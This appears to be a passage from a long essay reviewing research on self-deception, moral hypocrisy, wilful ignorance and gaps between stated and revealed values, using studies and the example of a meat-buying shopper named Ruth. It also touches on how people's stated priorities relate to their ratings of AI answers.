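Mele describes a study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that fits his account. Seventy-five women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine gives women a breast disease associated with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little, while among men, whom the claim did not threaten, consumption made much less difference. In another study, where the article described a milder danger, heavy consumers were as convinced as anyone else. This suggests that the women in the first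 study were not doubtful simply because they had noticed that caffeine had never harmed them.

Critics object that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. Mele replies that what people believe also depends on what they would lose by being wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of Josh, who loves a brand of chocolate and would hate to learn that its producer exploits farmers. He needs little evidence to believe that it doesn't. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he could lose his credibility by being wrong, so he would check more carefully. This explains some of the differences, but the critics point out that people with the same wishes and as much to lose may still react differently.

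Another objection is that self-deceivers often behave as if they know the truth. A student who insists she is doing well in biology but dreads her teacher's e-mails seems to know that she isn't. Mele answers that a suspicion would be enough to make her avoid the e-mails. Psychologists have tried to prove that people hold both beliefs at once. In the best-known attempt, Quattrone and Tversky had people keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told some that higher tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart and others that lower tolerance was, and repeated the test. Many people seem to have shifted their tolerance in whichever direction meant good news, but most denied trying to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied it also knew, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele thinks it is simpler to suppose that they had a motive,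 acted on it and never realised.

This disagreement affects what can be learned by questioning people. If a self-deceiver has the true belief hidden in her mind, a skilful interviewer might bring it out. On Mele's account, she may never have formed that belief, in which case there is nothing to bring out and only better evidence would help.

### Telling self-deception from its neighbours

Suppose a man says in a survey that he does half the housework, when he actually does a quarter. He might be in any of these positions.

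| Condition | What he believes | How he came to say it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ignorance | He does half | He is out all day and has never seen how much his wife does |
| Wishful thinking | He does half | He has little evidence either way and likes the idea |
| Self-deception | He does half | He has watched her do most of it and always finds a reason why that week didn't count |
| Wilful ignorance | He isn't sure | She offered to keep a list, and he said there was no need |
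| Hypocrisy | He does a quarter | He wants to look like a fair husband |

Philosophers dispute some of these boundaries. Mele suggests that wishful thinkers may differ from self-deceivers only in having weaker evidence against their beliefs, while others say that self-deceivers play a more active part in forming theirs. Richard Holton argues that a person who admits to ignoring evidence because she cherishes a belief is wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived, because she is not mistaken about herself.

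A self-deceived belief need not be pleasant. A jealous husband may become convinced on flimsy evidence that his wife is unfaithful, perhaps because he dreads being made a fool of more than being unfair to her.

All five men in the table give the same answer to the survey. To show self-deception, a study must establish that the person believes what he says and that a motive led him to believe it. Most experiments on moral self-knowledge establish only part of this.

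### Why people would deceive themselves

False beliefs can be dangerous, so it is puzzling that humans have evolved to protect them. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel propose that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar may give herself away with shifty eyes or a croaky voice, and keeping a false story straight takes effort. Someone who believes her own story avoids both problems, and if others discover it is false, they may forgive it as an honest mistake.

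If this is right, people should deceive themselves more when they have someone to convince, and people who believe a falsehood should be more convincing than people who merely assert it. The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested both predictions in 2019. After participants took a difficult test, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. In private, this half then overrated their performance more than the rest did. Participants were also more persuasive when partly random feedback had raised their confidence. This supports the hypothesis for beliefs about ability, but it does not show that people come to think themselves kind or honest for the same reason.

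The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to Trivers's hypothesis that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Some data suggest that people find self-deceivers less trustworthy. People are also bad at detecting lies, so it is less clear why a liar would need to believe her own. Often the self-deceiver fools only herself. Mele adds that Trivers paired his hypothesis with the wrong account of self-deception. Trivers assumes that a self-deceiver still believes the truth unconsciously, but that belief might produce the same telltale signs as a conscious one, so a person who had never formed it would make a better deceiver.

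According to a rival view, self-deception mainly protects self-esteem. On this view, people hold "positive illusions" about their abilities and prospects because such beliefs make them happier and healthier and encourage them to attempt more. Natural selection does not favour happiness for its own sake, so defenders have to show that the illusions also help people survive and reproduce, for example by leading them to claim resources that a more cautious rival would leave alone. If the view is right, people will flatter themselves even when nobody is watching, and those who do so more will tend to have higher self-esteem. Alternatively, self-deception may have no function and be just a side effect of how wishes and beliefs interact.

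### Flipping a coin in private

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied moral hypocrisy, their term for wanting to look fair without making the sacrifices that fairness requires. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, describe a typical experiment. Participants had to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger, and only one of the tasks came with a chance to win a prize. They could take the better task, give it away or flip a coin. About half chose the coin, and about nine in ten of those ended up with the better task, although a fair flip would have given it to only half of them.

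Dong and colleagues ran three online versions with 1,151 participants. The tasks were sums that took either five or twenty minutes. In two versions, participants used their own coin. In the third, the computer offered to choose at random but always assigned them the long task.

| Study | Participants | Took the short task openly | Chose coin or computer | Of those, took the short task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
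| Own coin | 218 | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Computer | 326 | 22% | 72% | 88% |
| Own coin, larger study | 607 | 53% | 40% | 69% |

The remaining participants took the long task. In the smallest study, 69 of the 101 people who chose the coin reported a result in their favour, when honest flipping would have produced about 50, so about 18 people ignored an unfavourable result. About half of those willing to cheat would have won anyway, so presumably about 37 were willing. Most people who chose the coin therefore seem to have respected the result. The 88 per cent in the computer study is more damning, because the computer had told all of them to do the long task. Some may have misunderstood the instructions, but it is hard to believe that most did.

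To find out what makes people behave this way, the researchers told some participants in the larger coin study, before the tasks, that they had scored higher on morality than about 90 per cent of people, and told others that they were about average. In the flattered group, 51 per cent chose the coin or the long task, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Flattery made no detectable difference to cheating afterwards. Dong and colleagues conclude that feeling morally superior improves public behaviour but not private behaviour. This goes beyond the evidence, because only 242 people used the coin, and a study of that size would miss an eight-point difference in cheating nearly three times out of four. In the two smaller studies, but not the larger one, the effect on public behaviour depended on how important people said morality was to them.

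The coin experiments show hypocrisy more clearly than self-deception. A person who knows she ignored the coin and hopes the experimenter won't notice has no false belief about herself. Batson's participants who chose the coin did rate themselves as more moral than did those who openly took the better task. But some of them had won the toss fairly, and the rest may have been trying to look good on the questionnaire too.

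In *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that people often manage their reputation deliberately. In two experiments, with 147 and 445 Chinese participants, people divided money with a recipient who did not know the total. A participant with 14 units could claim to have 8 and hand over 4, which would look like an equal split. Such lies were more common when the recipient would never learn the true total, though in the smaller experiment this held only for participants whom a separate test had classed as selfish. Participants who lied had just seen the true total and typed in a lower one, so it is hard to say they had deceived themselves.

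### Thinking oneself more moral than average

Questionnaires about character measure what people believe about themselves better than they measure character. In one survey that Mele cites, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. This tendency is even stronger for morality, and violent prisoners have rated themselves as more moral than law-abiding members of the public.

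Rating oneself above average can be reasonable. People know a great deal about their own honesty and little about a stranger's, so it makes sense for them to rate the stranger cautiously, near the middle of the scale. This caution alone would make most honest people rate themselves above average. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to separate the part of the gap between self-ratings and ratings of others that this caution can justify from the part it can't.

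In one study, 270 people rated how well 30 traits described them, how well the same traits described the average person, and how desirable each trait was. Some traits were moral, such as "honest" and "manipulative", while others concerned competence, such as "hard working", or sociability, such as "warm". For each extra point of desirability, people rated themselves 0.76 points higher on a moral trait, but rated the average person only 0.21 points higher.

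How much of this gap is reasonable depends on how typical people are. If nearly everyone describes herself similarly, a person's own character is a good guide to the average person's, and she should rate herself and the average person similarly. Tappin and McKay measured this by comparing each participant's self-ratings with the average self-rating for each trait. For moral traits the figure was 0.85, where 1 would mean that, on average, people's own ratings carried over fully to the group. A reasonable person should therefore expect the average person's ratings to rise 0.85 times as steeply as her own. If her ratings of the average person rise by 0.21, her self-ratings should rise by 0.21 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.25.

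| Traits | Rise in self-ratings | Rise in ratings of average person | Reasonable rise in self-ratings | People who went beyond the reasonable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 90% |
| Competence | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 50% |

By this test, people's high opinion of their own warmth was entirely reasonable, because people differ a lot in how sociable they are. Almost none of the gap between how moral people rated themselves and how moral they rated others was reasonable. Nearly everyone claimed to be honest and fair without allowing for others claiming the same.

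Participants rated their own honesty at 5.93 out of 7 on average, but rated the average person's at 4.44. If their self-ratings were correct, the average person's honesty would also be 5.93. A few very dishonest people could make it true that most people are more honest than average, but this would not explain the gap between the two ratings.

The method does not show which of the two ratings is wrong. People may judge strangers about right and exaggerate their own virtue, or they may be as honest as they say and too cynical about everyone else. Only in the first case would they be mistaken about themselves. Expecting too little of strangers can also be prudent, since trusting a dishonest person usually does more harm than doubting an honest one.

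People may also mean different things by the same word. A man who never lies but seldom helps anyone may think of fairness as keeping to the rules, while his neighbour thinks of it as sharing. Each might be fairer than most people by his own definition. Tappin and McKay reply that each man should then let others define fairness their own way too. That is a good reason for both to be less smug, but it doesn't show that either is wrong about how well he meets his own definition.

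The study also does not show that a motive caused the error. People may simply fail to use what they know about themselves as evidence about others. The results give little support to the theory that such illusions protect self-esteem. Unreasonably high ratings of one's own competence and sociability correlated with higher self-esteem (0.30 and 0.25), but unreasonably high ratings of one's own morality did not (−0.02), even though people with a better opinion of their own morality did have higher self-esteem.

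### Choosing not to know

A person can also protect her good opinion of herself by not finding out how her actions affect others. Economists study this with a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in 2007. A participant chooses between six dollars and five dollars for herself. In the open version, she knows that a stranger will get one dollar if she takes the six and five dollars if she takes the five. In the hidden version, either choice is equally likely to be the better one for the stranger. She doesn't know which it is, but she can find out for free by clicking a button.

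*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in versions of this game. Forty per cent chose not to find out, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when researchers gave people the information. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu describes this as a fall from 55 to 39 per cent.

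Vu also considers whether the people who stayed ignorant were just distracted or confused. If they were, she argues, those who clicked to see the information should have been no more generous than anyone else. But they were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who got the information automatically. So distraction doesn't explain all of the ignorance, and less generous people are more likely to choose not to know.

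This doesn't yet show that they wanted an excuse. Someone who would take the six dollars whatever happened to the stranger has no use for the information, and she may skip the button without thinking about her self-image. The better evidence for excuses comes from people who would have shared if they had known. We can roughly estimate how many there were if we assume that clicking the button does not itself make people kinder. If the 60 per cent who clicked were altruistic 62 per cent of the time, and the figure for everyone under full information is 55 per cent, then about 45 per cent of those who stayed ignorant would have shared if they had known the facts. That is about 18 per cent of all participants. Some of them were presumably avoiding an obligation they would otherwise have met, but others may just not have noticed the button or seen why it mattered.

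*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews later work and finds that the basic result replicates well. In the original experiment, 44 per cent of people stayed ignorant. Across 14 studies of the standard game from Vu and colleagues' collection, 45 per cent did (1,492 of 3,332 participants), and newer experiments have found the same behaviour. It has appeared among students and online workers, and even when ignorance cost people money.

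The rate of ignorance, however, ranged from 16 to 73 per cent in those 14 studies. In one experiment it fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. In another, it fell when the button and the choice of payment appeared on separate screens. Studies in Norway, and others involving donations or trust between participants, found no effect. Grossman and Hua accept that inattention and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance.

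Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants readily click the button when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice, even if not knowing is the default. If inattention were the only cause, they would overlook the button in that case too.

Social pressure may also explain the behaviour. People may share in the open version because they feel the experimenter expects it, while the hidden version gives them an excuse not to. They would then be protecting their reputation rather than their self-image. This fits with an experiment which found that ignorance can shield people from blame. But the behaviour has also appeared in a double-blind version of the game, which was meant to stop experimenters from linking choices to particular people. Social pressure is therefore less likely to be the only reason, although participants may not have fully believed that they were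 anonymous.

Evidence from outside the game is less clear. Grossman and Hua describe a 2025 study with mixed results on whether eating meat leads people to avoid learning about its harms. So it remains uncertain how much of people's neglect of farm animals comes from not wanting to know about those harms.

A participant who doesn't click has no false belief about the stranger's payment, and she knows that she chose not to look. She is not self-deceived by Holton's standard, but she may become so later if she tells herself that she would certainly have shared had she known.

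### Remembering selfish choices as generous

People can also deceive themselves by remembering their behaviour as better than it was. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 3,190 participants. Each participant divided money between herself and each of five anonymous strangers. After she had answered some other questions and taken a short numeracy test, the researchers unexpectedly asked what percentage she had given on average, and paid her if her answer was accurate.

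In four of the experiments, participants also said beforehand how much the person dividing the money could acceptably keep, so the researchers could compare people who fell short of their own standard with people who met it. The table shows how far remembered giving exceeded actual giving, in standard deviations, in the three experiments where people chose freely. The number of people is in brackets.

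| Experiment | Fell short of own standard | Met own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.54 (69) | 0.02 (165) |
| Online | 0.30 (143) | 0.04 (461) |
| Online, larger sample | 0.40 (231) | 0.02 (478) |

Most people met their own standard, and their memories of how much they gave were not biased in either direction. Only those who fell short remembered themselves as more generous than they had been, and even among them the error was far from universal. In the smaller online experiment, 79 of the 143 people who fell short recalled their giving exactly, and about two-thirds of the rest remembered giving more than they had.

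People who gave more than they thought necessary did not tend to remember giving less. This is evidence against an innocent explanation of why people who gave too little remember giving more, namely that people who can't quite remember assume they did what they normally consider fair. That assumption would distort memory in both directions.

Random memory errors could also account for some of the apparent self-flattery among stingy people, because someone who gave 10 per cent can misremember by at most 10 points downwards but by up to 90 points upwards. Carlson and colleagues can largely answer this objection, because people who gave little but met their own low standard showed no significant bias.

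In the last experiment, a stricter check, the researchers made new participants enter exactly the same five divisions as people who had chosen freely, and told them they weren't responsible for the choices. In the matched pairs, those who had freely fallen short of their own standard overstated their generosity by 0.42 standard deviations. Their partners, who had to remember the same numbers, overstated it by 0.11, which could be chance. The error therefore doesn't seem to come from the numbers themselves.

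The results were less clear when the researchers grouped the new participants by each person's own standard of fairness. Those whose forced choices fell below their standard still overstated their giving by 0.28. Carlson and colleagues point out that the error occurred only among those who said they felt some responsibility, which fits their theory that people misremember to avoid feeling guilty. But the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to feel responsible, and those who said they felt responsible for forced choices may not have followed the instructions.

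People may also have remembered correctly and lied. Lying would have lost them a little money, but some people will give up a small sum to look better, even to a stranger. Carlson and colleagues consider this unlikely because the choices were anonymous, and because people's answers had little relation to their scores on a questionnaire that measures the tendency to present oneself favourably. These are good reasons to think that at least some of the errors were sincere. Of the experiments in this area, theirs comes closest to showing that people sincerely hold a false belief about their conduct because the truth would reflect badly on them.

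### Believing a score obtained by cheating

In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) tested how long such beliefs last. They gave 71 people four general-knowledge tests of ten questions each. Half the participants had the answers to the first test printed at the bottom of the page, with a note that they could check their answers but should do their own work. These participants averaged 7.89, against 4.51 for the others, so many had evidently used the answers. Before each later test, which had no answers, everyone looked at the questions and predicted their score.

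| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had answers to Test 1: predicted | 6.28 | 5.72 | 5.53 |
| Had answers to Test 1: scored | 4.94 | 5.06 | 5.11 |
| Never had answers: predicted | 5.46 | 5.06 | 5.03 |
| Never had answers: scored | 5.00 | 4.77 | 4.86 |

People who had seen the answers to one test overestimated their score on the next by 1.34 points. They seem to have credited themselves with part of their earlier success, though they didn't expect to repeat it. The error shrank as they took more tests. Chance and colleagues conclude that self-deception fades when people repeatedly face evidence of their true ability.

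In a second study, with 148 people, one group had the answers to both Test 1 and Test 3. On Test 4 this group predicted 5.75 and scored 5.28, and the researchers took this as a sign that cheating again had revived the inflated belief. Comparing the two studies makes this doubtful, and the evidence that the belief returns is weaker than the evidence that it fades. The group with a second chance to cheat overestimated its score by 0.47 points, but people in the first study, who had no second chance, overestimated theirs on the same test by 0.42. Only the larger gap was statistically significant, but the second study had more than twice as many people with access to answers, which could explain why.

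The participants may also have overestimated their scores without any wish to fool themselves. People who read an answer often feel that they knew it all along, and they may be unable to tell how many questions they would have got right without help. Chance and colleagues suggest testing this by asking people to predict someone else's score after that person has had the answers. If they overestimated just as much, the error would not depend on a wish to think well of oneself.

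Embarrassment is another possible explanation, since predicting a low score could look like a confession. The researchers tried to prevent this by showing people the new questions before they predicted, so that they could blame a low prediction on the questions. In the 71-person study, the size of the error was also unrelated to a measure of how much people try to impress others. It was related to a measure of how much they deceive themselves, with a correlation of 0.40 among those who had the answers, but that figure is very uncertain because the group had only 36 people.

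### From conduct to values

Carlson and colleagues give good evidence that some people think they acted better than they did. The cold-water study suggests that people can also be wrong about why they acted, since most participants denied trying to change their result. Neither finding shows that people are wrong about what they value. A man who gave 20 per cent, remembers giving 30 and says that half would be fair is wrong about how much he gave, but not necessarily about what is fair.

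His mistake may even be a sign that he cares. People who met their own standard had nothing to hide from themselves and remembered accurately, even when the standard was low. In *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure*, the philosopher Jordan MacKenzie argues that self-deception is always motivated by something the person values. Her example is Florence Foster Jenkins, a New York socialite who sang badly, surrounded herself with flatterers and dismissed harsh reviews as jealousy. Someone who didn't care about singing well would have had no reason to do this.

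It is harder to say exactly what such a person values. Jenkins might have wanted to sing well, or only to think of herself as a good singer. The man who misremembers his giving might want to be fair, or only to feel fair. MacKenzie argues that Jenkins really did value good singing. She distinguishes the values people endorse from the values they live by, and thinks self-deception often begins when the two differ. She admits that for more than five years she believed she would soon watch a certain art film. She was wrong about what she would do, but she may be right that she thinks such films are worth watching.

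For a researcher who wants to know what people value, "What would be a fair share?" is therefore a safer question than "How fair are you?" The evidence of flattering error is strongest when people describe their own conduct, and the first question does not depend on their remembering or admitting what they did. The answer could still be self-serving, because a person can also avoid guilt by lowering her standard. In one of Carlson and colleagues' experiments, half the participants stated their standard before they knew that they would be dividing the money and half afterwards, and the timing made no difference to the results. But they were dividing a small sum with a stranger they would never meet, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a landlord would keep the same idea of a fair rent if she became a tenant.

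## When words and deeds conflict, which shows what a person values

Ruth says that animal suffering matters, but every week she buys factory-farmed pork and chicken. Her stated preference conflicts with her revealed one. Her shopping might show what she values, and her words only how she wants to appear. Or she might value what she says she values, and buy the meat out of weakness or habit. She might have had no settled view until someone asked. Or her values might be whatever she sincerely believes they are.

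Many people are in a similar position. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, report that 61 per cent of Californian voters backed a 2018 ban on selling eggs from caged hens, though cage-free eggs made up only 14 per cent of egg consumption. Some of those voters may never have bought eggs, so Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, compared each person's vote with the same person's shopping. Participants spent real money on a cheap cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a dearer cage-free one, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Then they voted on whether to ban the cheap cookie for their group. About 80 per cent of those who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted for the ban, according to the economist Jayson Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*

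### What Ruth's shopping shows

Ruth might say that animals matter even if she didn't care, because saying so is free and may win her approval. Humane pork costs extra, so if she won't buy it, she presumably doesn't care enough to pay more. Faunalytics' *The Role Of Moral Hypocrisy In Buying Meat* suggests that some shoppers want to appear moral without bearing the cost. Vukina and colleagues cite a comparison of shop purchases with experiments. Shoppers paid about the premium for organic eggs that the experiments had suggested, but a significantly smaller premium for cage-free eggs, perhaps because people exaggerate their concern for hens when researchers are watching.

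But a purchase shows only that Ruth prefers the money to the difference that one purchase makes. Vukina and colleagues explain with a simple model why she might still vote for a ban. Suppose it is worth *v* to her to prevent the sale of a dozen caged eggs, whoever would have bought them. If cage-free eggs cost *d* more, she buys them only when *v* is at least *d*. A ban costs her *d* too, but it also stops the *N* other people who buy caged eggs, so she favours it when

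*v* × (1 + *N*) ≥ *d*.

If cage-free eggs cost two dollars more per dozen and 999 other people each buy a dozen, a person who values each cage-free dozen at an extra cent will buy caged eggs, because switching would cost her two dollars for one cent's worth of good. She will also vote to ban caged eggs, because the ban would do ten dollars' worth of good for the same two dollars. Her purchase and her vote both accurately reflect the same value.

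The cookie experiment counts somewhat against this explanation. In the model, the gap between votes and purchases should grow with the size of the group, but Lusk reports that it was larger in groups of about five than in groups of about fifty. The model may still explain part of the gap in California, where a ban affects millions of buyers.

### What Ruth's words show

Ruth may also fail to do what she thinks best. Perhaps she shops when she is tired, reaches for the packet she always buys and regrets it on the way home. If so, her words are the better guide, because they express the standard by which she judges her own conduct. For the same reason, people believe a smoker who says he wants to quit. A person can show that she means what she says by supporting rules that would stop her giving in. Voters in the cookie experiment did something similar when they tried to ban what they had just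 chosen.

But a person can't act against a value without limit and still hold it. MacKenzie imagines someone who claims to care deeply about the environment but drives a Hummer, supports illegal destruction of the rainforest and would never give to a conservation charity. It is hard to make sense of that claim. By contrast, an environmentalist who flies to see a dying relative and regrets having to plainly does care. Ruth's case depends on details such as whether she feels any regret, and whether she buys the better chicken when it costs only a few cents more. If she does neither, she is more likely to care very little than to be weak-willed.

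### Whether she had a view before anyone asked

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in the 1990s that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. On this view, Ruth forms one preference when a question about farming makes her think of pigs and another when a supermarket shelf makes her think of dinner, and neither is more truly hers.

This would explain why the same people chose differently as shoppers and as voters. Lusk's team tested several other explanations. Clearer information about the eggs narrowed the gap a little, but the share of votes for the ban still exceeded the share of cage-free purchases by 15 to 20 percentage points. Lusk concludes that people may have different preferences when they vote and when they shop, but admits this explanation is not very satisfying. He also reached it by elimination, so an explanation that nobody tested could still be right.

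Experiments on choice blindness, which means failing to notice that one's choice has been switched, offer more direct evidence. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. They noticed 13 per cent of the switches at once and no more than 26 per cent in all. Many gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that other researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains.

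People may have only a slight preference between two strangers' faces, but the park survey described earlier found the same effect with moral opinions. Fifty-three per cent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of at least one answer they had given minutes before. Even when the original answer was at the end of the scale, participants missed nearly a third of the reversals.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real attitudes, since that would mean half of Sweden has no view on the most prominent current moral issues. They suggest that some participants may have been open to both sides of a hard question. People also have good reason to trust an answer in their own handwriting, and someone who trusts it may defend it before checking whether she agrees. So the experiments show that people can easily lose track of an opinion, but not that they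 had none. Ruth might argue for cheap meat if someone secretly reversed her answer, but this wouldn't show that she was indifferent when she gave it.

### What people can report about their choices

People may also be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another of their studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the related answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their answers by saying, for example,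 that their mothers used Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices with general theories about what usually causes such choices. These explanations are right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong when it is not. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Some may also have been right that another cause mattered more.

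A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may correctly report that she compared the stockings and found the last pair smoothest, without knowing that its position made it seem smoother. People can therefore be wrong about what caused a choice without being wrong about their values. If Ruth says she bought a packet because of its price, when the real cause was its place at eye level, she may still be right that she cares about pigs.

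People do much better when asked how much weight they gave to the features they were comparing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in nine respects and then report the weight they had given each. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57 in three studies. Many participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

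In two further studies, observers who saw the same choices were less accurate at working out the weights than the people who had made them, even though the observers earned money for accuracy. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that even correct self-reports come from general theories, since observers could apply those theories equally well.

### Stated priorities and ratings of AI answers

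Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they value in AI answers with how they score actual answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset collected by other researchers in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important different qualities of an answer were to them. Chen and colleagues analysed seven of these qualities, including whether the answer was factual, safe or creative. In each later conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 scored answers from 21 models.

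If people know what they want, those who care most about facts should reward factual answers more than others do. Checking this requires a measure of how factual an answer is, and Chen and colleagues tried three. The simplest was a single feature of the text, such as the frequency of numbers and capitalised words for factuality, or of cautionary phrases for safety. The second combined twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's impressions of each quality. The third was other participants' average impression of the model that wrote the answer, such as how factual they had found it, without using the text itself.

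| Measure of each quality | Average link between stated priority and scores |
|---|---|
| Text feature chosen to match it | 0.00 |
| Combination of twelve text features | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.85 |

The link measures how much more people rewarded a quality if they had given it higher priority. It compares people whose priority for the quality differed by one standard deviation, and is the number of extra points that those with the higher priority gave for a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality.

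When the researchers measured qualities such as factuality and safety as readers perceived them, they found a link between what participants said they wanted and how they scored answers. When they used the matching text features instead, they found no link on average in the same people's scores. Most of these features were bad measures of the qualities. Other things equal, participants found answers with more numbers and names hardly any more factual, and answers with more warnings hardly any safer. Someone could therefore want facts, reward the answers she found factual and still show no link on this measure. A researcher who had used only the text features might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

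Chen and colleagues tested whether the link only reflects some models being better at everything. They mismatched the qualities, for example by comparing the priority people gave to one quality with others' perceptions of a different one. The average link was −0.06 for these mismatched pairs, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs when they tested the perception measure alone. Part of that measure's advantage may still come from averaging many people's impressions of a model, which leaves less noise than a word count from one answer.

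The link is also weak. An extra standard deviation of length was worth 5.56 points, and knowing someone's priorities did not detectably improve predictions of which of two new answers they would prefer. People may also know what they want without being good at recognising it. Participants saw longer answers as more factual, so someone who sincerely wants facts may end up rewarding length.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict this, perhaps because none of the seven was about length. So a mismatch between someone's general priorities and her choices may only mean that nobody asked her about the quality that influenced those choices.

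If Ruth thinks the green field on a packet of pork means that the pigs lived outdoors, her purchase is a poor measure of how much she values their welfare. To test whether her words match her deeds, a researcher would need to know how humane she thinks each product is, as well as how humane it is.

### Ruth's model of herself

Even a complete record of Ruth's purchases would not show what she values. She could be indifferent to pigs and shopping accordingly, or she could care about them and be failing to act on it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that behaviour alone can never reveal the values of someone who makes mistakes, because any action could come from many combinations of values and errors.

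Yet people can often tell when someone claims a value he doesn't have, because he hesitates or grimaces. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong explains this by proposing that everyone has a model of their own values and uses it to interpret other people. He takes this model to define the person's values. Because these models are similar, people tend to agree about what others value. A person's own values also feel like facts to her, so lying about them produces the same signs as lying about a fact.

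Armstrong therefore suggests training an AI system to detect lies about factual matters, then giving it a large collection of people's statements about their values. Statements it classed as sincere would be evidence of what people value. This would discount insincere claims without treating every lapse as a value, but it assumes that lying about values resembles lying about facts, and he reports no test of that assumption.

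Even a perfect lie detector would leave Ruth's case unclear. One reader commented that we learn very little from "I value animals" and would learn more from "I value animals more than economic growth". Ruth can sincerely say that animals matter and just as sincerely prefer to save six dollars. A lie detector would also class people as sincere when they are wrong about themselves. Another reader objected that most people he had seen falsely claim to be kind or animal-loving believed it, and overlooked their own behaviour.

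### If Ruth deceives herself

Suppose Ruth switches channels when a documentary shows a pig farm, and wrongly believes, without checking, that her supermarket's suppliers treat animals well. Her purchases then show what she is willing to buy while she holds a false belief and avoids evidence against it. A survey of 3,054 people, described by the economist Nicolas Treich, provides some evidence of such beliefs. Participants underestimated the suffering of farm animals, and those who ate more meat underestimated it more. But the survey doesn't show that eating meat caused the error, because people who think animals suffer little may eat more meat for that reason.

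Learning the facts might not change what Ruth wants. *Neutralising the meat paradox* (2018), an experiment with 460 people, found that those who saw the life of an Australian lamb raised for meat felt worse than those who read about the nutritional benefits of meat, but their attachment to meat stayed the same. This gives some support to the view that shopping shows what people value, though the study measured feelings and attitudes rather than later purchases. But Ruth also switches channels, and she would have less reason to do that if she didn't care about pigs.

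Self-deception can affect Ruth's words too. If she came to praise kindness to animals because her friends approve of it, her praise is weak evidence that she cares, since she would probably have said the same thing even if she didn't. But she may still be committed to kindness as a standard, which she would defend in an argument and accept when someone criticises her.

On Armstrong's account, a self-deceived Ruth may have the values she thinks she has, because her model of herself defines them, and be wrong only about whether she lives up to them. Self-deception fits less well with the idea that she had no view until someone asked. If MacKenzie is right that people deceive themselves only about things they value, Ruth's avoidance is evidence that she had a value before anyone asked.

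That value might be her good opinion of herself rather than the welfare of pigs. MacKenzie considers a similar case, in which a man stays with his partner for security but tells himself that he stays for love. She accepts that he values security in the sense that he lives by it. But he hides this from himself because he wants to be someone who stays only for love, and she takes staying for love to be the value he endorses. By the same reasoning, Ruth lives by cheapness and endorses kindness. This reasoning is less convincing for Ruth, because a wish to think of herself as kind would make her avoid the documentary even if she cared little about the pigs.

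Whichever it is, self-deception keeps her from acting on the value behind it. If she believes the farms are humane, she has no reason to shop elsewhere, so she may care more than her shopping suggests. MacKenzie adds that valuing something properly includes wanting to know about it and how well one is serving it, so a person who avoids the facts about pigs falls short whatever she buys.

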